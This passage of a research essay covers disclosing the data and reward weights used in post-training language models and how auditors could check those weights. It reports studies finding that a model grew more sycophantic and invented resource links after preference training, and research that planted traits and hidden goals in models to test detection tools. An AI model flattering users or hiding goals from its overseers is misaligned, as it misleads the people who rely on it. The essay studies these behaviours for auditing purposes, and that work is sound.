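For filters, the record should give the rule, the number of examples before and after, and the removal rate by subject, because a filter that removes few examples overall can still remove most of those on one subject. For example, a quality filter might remove 10,000 of 110,000 general chat examples, or 9%. If 2,000 of the original examples concerned contested political questions and the filter removed 1,500 of those, it removed 75% of the data most likely to affect the model's political answers.

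### Annotators and rewards

Preference data need a count of how much each person contributed. Publishing a row for every annotator would take space and risk exposing people, but one number can summarise the distribution. If annotator i has total weight wᵢ, the effective number of annotators is

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

N_eff equals K when K annotators contribute equally, and is about 1 when one person supplies nearly all the data. The formula comes from the statistics of averages: if the annotators' judgements vary independently and by the same amount, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of N_eff people's judgements.

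If 100 people label 20,000 pairs, with ten of them labelling 1,100 each and the other ninety labelling 100 each, the weights sum to 20,000 and their squares sum to 13 million. N_eff is then 400 million divided by 13 million, or about 31. A report that "100 annotators" shaped the model would be true but would omit that ten of them supplied 55% of the labels. If one AI judge then labels another 20,000 pairs, N_eff falls to 3.9, because that judge supplies half of the training signal.

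Thirty-one effective annotators could all live in one city or all follow the same strict instructions. The record should therefore also give the share of each relevant group (pooling small ones for privacy), the instructions, and the rule for combining conflicting labels. Users who click feedback buttons also count as annotators if the developer trains on their clicks.

In reinforcement learning, the nominal weights can be even more misleading. Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score with weight 1 to a safety score with weight 2. If responses to the same prompt typically differ by 0.5 in helpfulness and 0.1 in safety, the weighted differences are 0.5 and 0.2. With β = 0.1 and no division by the standard deviation, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of the more helpful response by about 148 and those of the safer one by about 7. A reader needs β, the typical spread of each score,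 and the rule for scaling rewards to see that helpfulness dominates.

Some of these weights don't exist until training starts. If a GRPO run has 5,000 safety prompts and the model's responses to 4,500 of them always pass, only the scores on the other 500 affect the model. A training plan can't show this, so developers would have to log, for each domain, how often sampled responses to the same prompt differ in score.

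### Who decided, and why

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that laws on dataset transparency won't produce accountability while the practices and rationales behind the data stay hidden. Disclosing only the weights would have the same fault, because a loss weight of 2 on safety data might come from a careful comparison, a manager's instruction, or a default that nobody questioned.

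For each important choice, the record should name the responsible role, the date, the alternatives considered, and the test that decided it. The entry for the invented run might record that in March the head of post-training chose a safety weight of 2 over 1 and 4, because 4 made the model refuse too many harmless requests, and that nobody tested the effect on political answers. If an algorithm chose the mixture, the record should list the tests or validation losses in its objective and how much each counted.

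"Expert intuition", the Olmo 3 developers' phrase, is an acceptable entry because it shows that no measurement supports the choice. A polished justification written afterwards might conceal this. For annotators, the most useful explanation would be which of Coyne's three roles they had. Readers need to know whether annotators were there to apply the developer's policy or to represent the public before they can judge whether it was right to exclude those who disagreed with the developer.

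### Secrecy, cost and gaming

The most serious objection to publishing a full record is that competitors could copy a good data mixture without paying for the experiments needed to find it. Safety data raise a further concern, since attackers could use a detailed list of the subjects covered to find those with few examples.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator addresses both concerns, and Europe already has a channel for it. But the public and independent researchers would learn nothing from it, and the regulator would need staff who can interpret the numbers.

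Publishing ranges is a compromise that the European Commission already uses for total size. With bands of under 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 30% and over 30%, the invented run would report safety in the second band and mathematics in the fourth. But safety could fall from 9% to 1.5% without changing bands. A better design might use narrow bands for data about safety, politics and personal advice and combine everything else into one figure. Most of the commercial value probably lies in how a developer balances mathematics, coding and other skills, which matters less to people studying a model's values. The two kinds of data can't be fully separated, because coding data can also carry a political leaning.

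The cost objection is strong against some disclosure laws but weaker against a weight record. Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that AB 412, a California bill that would make developers list the copyrighted works they train on, requires information that often doesn't exist and would entrench the largest companies. A training program, by contrast, already computes how often it draws each example and what factor it applies, so for a new run, keeping a record mostly means saving those numbers. Sorting examples by subject and getting annotator identifiers from outside vendors would cost more. Records for old models would be harder still to produce, since the logs may be gone. For models released before August 2025, the European Commission's *General FAQ* lets developers leave gaps in the public summary if they explain them, and the same allowance would suit a weight record.

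Developers could also manipulate a record. They could split a dataset to keep each part below a threshold, but the Commission anticipated this and measures datasets before any splitting. They could file easy examples under "safety", which fixed categories and published samples would make harder. They could also raise a share that outsiders watch without improving the model, which is a reason not to set targets. In the Tulu 3 experiments described earlier, the safety score was lower when the safety share was raised from 6% to 17%, so a legal minimum could reward the wrong mixture. None of these measures would stop a developer from reporting false numbers, which only an auditor with access to the logs or the model might detect.

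A full record would not be enough to infer a model's values, because reweighting the examples that seem responsible for a trait often changes little, and some traits come from pretraining or from a teacher model. The record would be more useful for comparing versions of a model. If a new version refuses more often, and its record shows that harmless requests resembling harmful ones fell from 20% of the safety examples to 2%, researchers have a specific explanation to test.

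## How could an auditor check the weights and their effects?

An auditor has to check that the developer used the weights it reported, and measure how those weights affected the model's values. The developer's record isn't enough, because it could be wrong, and even an accurate record doesn't show the weights' effects. How much an auditor can check depends on their access. Retraining the model gives the most direct evidence, but it requires the data, the code and saved copies of the model. An auditor with only the finished model can learn very little about how the training examples were weighted.

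### With the data, code and checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An auditor can test the recorded data and example weights by using them to rerun training from one checkpoint and seeing whether the result matches the next. To measure a weight's effect, the auditor has to change it and train again.

Small training runs reduce the compute needed to check how weights affect a model. *CausalMix* (2026) describes 512 runs on different mixtures of the Tulu 3 data. Each run used 100,000 examples, and safety was one of five domains. The runs were meant to find a better mixture, but an auditor could use the same approach to study a single source.

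In the previous section's invented SFT run, safety data had a loss weight of 2 and an effective share of 5%. An auditor might check that weight as follows.

1. Choose the tests, and the smallest change that would matter, before training anything. Suitable tests are refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless look-alikes, and a forced-choice test of values in which refusing is never the best answer.
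2. Cut every source to a tenth of its size. Train from the original starting checkpoint with safety weights of 0, 2 and 4, which give effective shares of 0%, 5% and 9.5%.
3. As a control, keep the safety weight at 2 and delete a random set of other examples that supplies 5% of the training signal. In a second control, double the weight of such a set.
4. Run all five conditions with the same eight random seeds, drawing a new control set for each seed.
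5. Compare the runs without safety data with the deletion control, and the runs with a safety weight of 4 with the doubling control.

The 40 runs would take about as much compute as four full SFT runs. Using eight seeds per condition rather than three is worth the extra compute. If refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about 2.1 points with eight seeds and 4.5 points with three.

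The auditor should also put every model through the later stages of training, because DPO can reverse a change that SFT made. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows one way to do this. A version of OLMo 2 that had seen certain documents and a control version both went through the same SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with identical data, order, settings and seeds.

Small runs can give misleading results. In *Thomson*, the best mixture for small models would have been worse than the hand-tuned one at full size. An auditor should therefore first check that the runs with unchanged weights score about the same as the released model. If deleting the safety data changes nothing, the rest of the data may teach the same behaviour. The auditor could test this with further runs that use replaced responses.

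### With the data and the starting model

Retraining is slow, and it reveals only the changes that the auditor thought to test. It is faster to predict from the data which values will rise and which will fall. Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) tried this with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*

A forced-choice test of Olmo used 43,960 queries, each of which set two of 265 values against each other. For every query, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 example answers, seven for each value, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. A judge model used these examples to place Olmo's answer on the scale for each value, and the value with the higher position won.

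Safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed little.

The researchers predicted the effect of DPO without training by measuring how the SFT model's internal activity differed between the two responses in each preference pair, as in Goodfire's probe method. They derived a direction for each value from the test's example answers. They then averaged the dot products between the pairs' differences and each value's direction to estimate how strongly the dataset pushes the model towards that value. The ranking of values by this estimate had a correlation of 0.741 with their ranking by the change DPO produced. Using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions.

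However, Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from fewer refusals. As described earlier, forced-choice tests can make one habit look like several values. An auditor who knew only that refusals would fall could have ranked many of the 265 values correctly. The researchers therefore built a second test, using queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and example answers that were not refusals. The changes still followed each value's link to refusal, though less closely, which suggests a broader shift from caution to permissiveness.

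The method ranks values but doesn't estimate how far each will move, and it can get the direction wrong. In one harmlessness dataset, the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make Olmo safer. Training instead made Olmo less safe, apparently because even the preferred responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written.

A fixed list of values can also miss unexpected changes. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable ideas such as refusal or religious texts. They studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs made for Olmo 3, using a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already gone through SFT.

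1. Group features that tend to be active together into concepts.
2. Group preference pairs whose responses involve similar concepts, ignoring which response the label prefers.
3. Within each group, measure how much more often a concept appears in preferred responses than in rejected ones, then subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset. Without this subtraction, many concepts would look rewarded just because preferred responses are longer.
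4. Keep the results that point the same way in both halves of the data, and rank them by size.

The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how concepts changed after DPO. A second version, which grouped the pairs by prompt to predict changes on particular kinds of request, explained 58%. Many of its groups held only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have a clear effect. The prompts in both tests came from Dolci, so the figures may be lower for unfamiliar requests.

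The method found pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and the model did become less safe after DPO. Other changes would have escaped most tests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that sycophancy stayed about the same overall but rose in answers to nonsensical physics questions. The model also invented links when users wanted resources on sensitive topics, and it readily wrote fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas. Goodfire could only partly correct the sycophancy and the invented links. Independent replication would be valuable because this is the company's own account and it is building the method into a product.

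The researchers also tested the method on a trait they had planted by altering 5% of the SFT and preference data so that responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. Goodfire reports that the method identified the problem and that changes to training corrected it. An auditor could plant a trait in the same way to learn how much its own tools miss.

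This work needed unusual access to individual preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations, all of which Ai2, the developer of Olmo, publishes (Ai2, 2026).

An auditor who has the preference data but no model can still find out what the labels reward. An early method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), turns preference data into written principles. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues look for recurring differences between the two responses in each pair and have a language model name them. They then estimate how each difference affects a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. Some of their results from five datasets are below.

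| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

A developer who mixes LMArena with HH-RLHF combines labels that count against refusal with labels that often favour it, and the relative weight of the two datasets helps determine which preference the model learns. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in LMArena, a reward model's safety score rose by 37% with no loss of general performance.

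They also examined which preferences a dataset can measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but PRISM's paired responses differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ in content and values. Weighting annotators differently cannot make up for the low "value gap" that Bhatia and colleagues described, where both responses take the same stance.

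### With only the model

An auditor without the training data can compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran both versions on random web text and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first few tokens. They translated this difference into words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". With this information, an AI agent identified the broad subject of the training data for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

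Those models had trained on a single narrow subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The method could expose a narrow dataset that a developer added late, but it would reveal little about the example weights in a normal mixture.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to recover the proportion of each domain in the training data. They blend the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models to create 15 intermediate models. For each one, they measure how strongly training on sample texts from each domain would push it towards the fine-tuned model. A small network, trained on models with known mixtures, converts these measurements into estimates of each domain's share.

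The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. Both models are small and old, and the "domains" were categories within a single dataset, such as news topics. Even the smaller error would be too large for an auditor to tell a 1% safety share from a 5% share. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method works on models that have gone through several stages of training.

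*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates a pretraining mixture from a model's text alone. It collects the model's responses to neutral prompts, sorts them into domains with a classifier, and corrects for the classifier's known error rates. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of web text but also labels 30% of book text as web. If it labels 78% of the model's output as web, the true web share x satisfies 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.78, so x is 80%. With six broad domains, the estimates for OLMo-1B and two LLaMA models overlapped with the published mixtures by 94% to 95%.

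The correction fails when domains look alike. If the classifier labels 52% of one source and 50% of another as "web", a one-percentage-point error in the observed figure changes the estimated share by 50 points. When Luo and colleagues tried to separate two overlapping collections of web text, accuracy for the smaller LLaMA model fell from 95% to 42%. Post-training sources could be just as hard to separate, since one teacher model may write many of them.

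Other clues are even weaker. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes how to infer proportions from a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but developers normally fix the tokenizer before post-training. Testing whether a model was trained on a particular document is also unreliable. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents identified only 4.8% of the seen ones after DPO.

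Auditors can sometimes find a goal that researchers have planted in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites work by Bricken and colleagues (2025), whose AI agents uncovered a model's hidden goal. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that the training method and the way researchers generate the data affect how easily they can read a planted behaviour from a model's internal activity. A tool that finds one planted goal could therefore miss the same goal in a model trained differently.

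### Why values don't reveal weights

An auditor might hope to work backwards from a model's answers to the weights that produced them. Even in the ideal case, many different weightings lead to the same answers. Suppose that three sources give answer B 0%, 20% and 100% of the time. A model that reproduces its weighted data gives B with probability

p(B) = 0·s₁ + 0.2·s₂ + 1·s₃

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the sources' shares of the total weight on similar prompts. If the model answers B 20% of the time, the shares could be 0%, 100% and 0%. They could also be 80%, 0% and 20%, or 40%, 50% and 10%. Other questions would supply more equations, but to write them down the auditor would need to know how each source answers each question, which normally requires the data.

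Training settings add to the ambiguity. Suppose a model starts out undecided between A and B, and DPO reaches its theoretical optimum. The model will choose A 90% of the time if 90% of the labels favour A and β is 1, or if 55.5% of the labels favour A and β is 0.1.

Post-training can also make different models more alike. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test built on conflicts between social roles, found that rigorous instruction tuning narrowed models' reasoning to benevolence, security and universalism. Two developers could produce that profile with different data and weights.

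An auditor can still test a record of the example weights against the model's values by retraining the model several times with those weights. If every copy refuses far less often than the released model, the record is probably wrong or incomplete. A match would be weaker evidence that the record is right, because other weights could have produced the same refusal rate.

### With logs and cryptographic evidence

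Retraining and prediction both assume that the developer has handed over the data it really used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents several ways for an auditor to check a training transcript from a developer that might lie. The transcript contains the data, the training code and settings, and regular checkpoints.

- A model fits data it has just seen unusually well, so its loss on each block of data should drop at the next checkpoint. A block without this drop may never have been in the training run.
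- The auditor can rerun selected segments of training and measure how far each result is from the reported checkpoint, allowing for small random differences between computers.
- The developer must derive the random seed that sets the data order from a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. This makes it very hard to find a different dataset that would fit the same checkpoints.

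Checking the seed and the loss on 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. Rerunning segments takes more compute on top of that.

Choi and colleagues tested hidden changes to the data but not to loss weights. Their results suggest that the checks would catch some altered weights and miss others. The loss check could detect even fairly small omissions in GPT-2, so it should also catch examples secretly given a weight of zero. It would probably miss a secretly doubled weight, because every example is still in the data. Rerunning the segment with the recorded weights might reveal the doubling if the source is large enough. Doubling the weight of a source with a 5% share resembles adding 5% more data, and reruns detected an addition of that size when it was computer code. Extra weight on the roughly 250 invention questions in Tulu 3 would be much harder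 to detect, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions.

To catch altered weights, the auditor also has to rerun a segment in which the developer altered them. If the developer altered the weights in nine of 18 segments, a random choice of three would include an altered one 90% of the time. If the developer altered only one segment, the chance would be 17%. Rerunning three segments takes a sixth of the computation used in the original training.

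A developer might also hide a change by misreporting a setting such as the learning rate, a loss weight or an averaging rule, so an auditor needs to verify the code as well as the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to verify both. The checks would run on a secure computing cluster that both the developer and the auditor trust, and the auditor would see only hashes of the confidential material.

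Reinforcement learning is a larger gap. The scheme of Choi and colleagues doesn't apply to it, because the developer can't hash the model's own responses in advance. A transcript also can't show what happened before training began, such as whose labels the developer threw away.

### Comparing the four kinds of access

| What the auditor has | Cost | What the auditor can establish | Main weakness |
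|---|---|---|---|
| Data, code and checkpoints | High: about four full SFT runs in the example above | How far changing one weight moves the chosen values | Small runs may not match the full model |
| Data and starting model | Low: no training, and a sample of the data may be enough | Which values or concepts the data favour | Predictions can be wrong, and may mostly reflect refusals |
| Finished model, ideally with the original | Usually low | Expressed values, and sometimes the subject of narrow fine-tuning | Can't identify the weights |
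| Verified transcript | About 1.3% of training compute, plus any reruns | Whether the developer used the stated data | Misses small changes and doesn't cover reinforcement learning |

An auditor with full access could combine these methods, using prediction to choose a few values to test and doing the expensive retraining runs only for those. They would check the transcripts first, since experiments on false data would be wasted. Outside researchers who have only the finished model can show that a new version refuses more often, but they can't tell whether a change in the example weights caused this.
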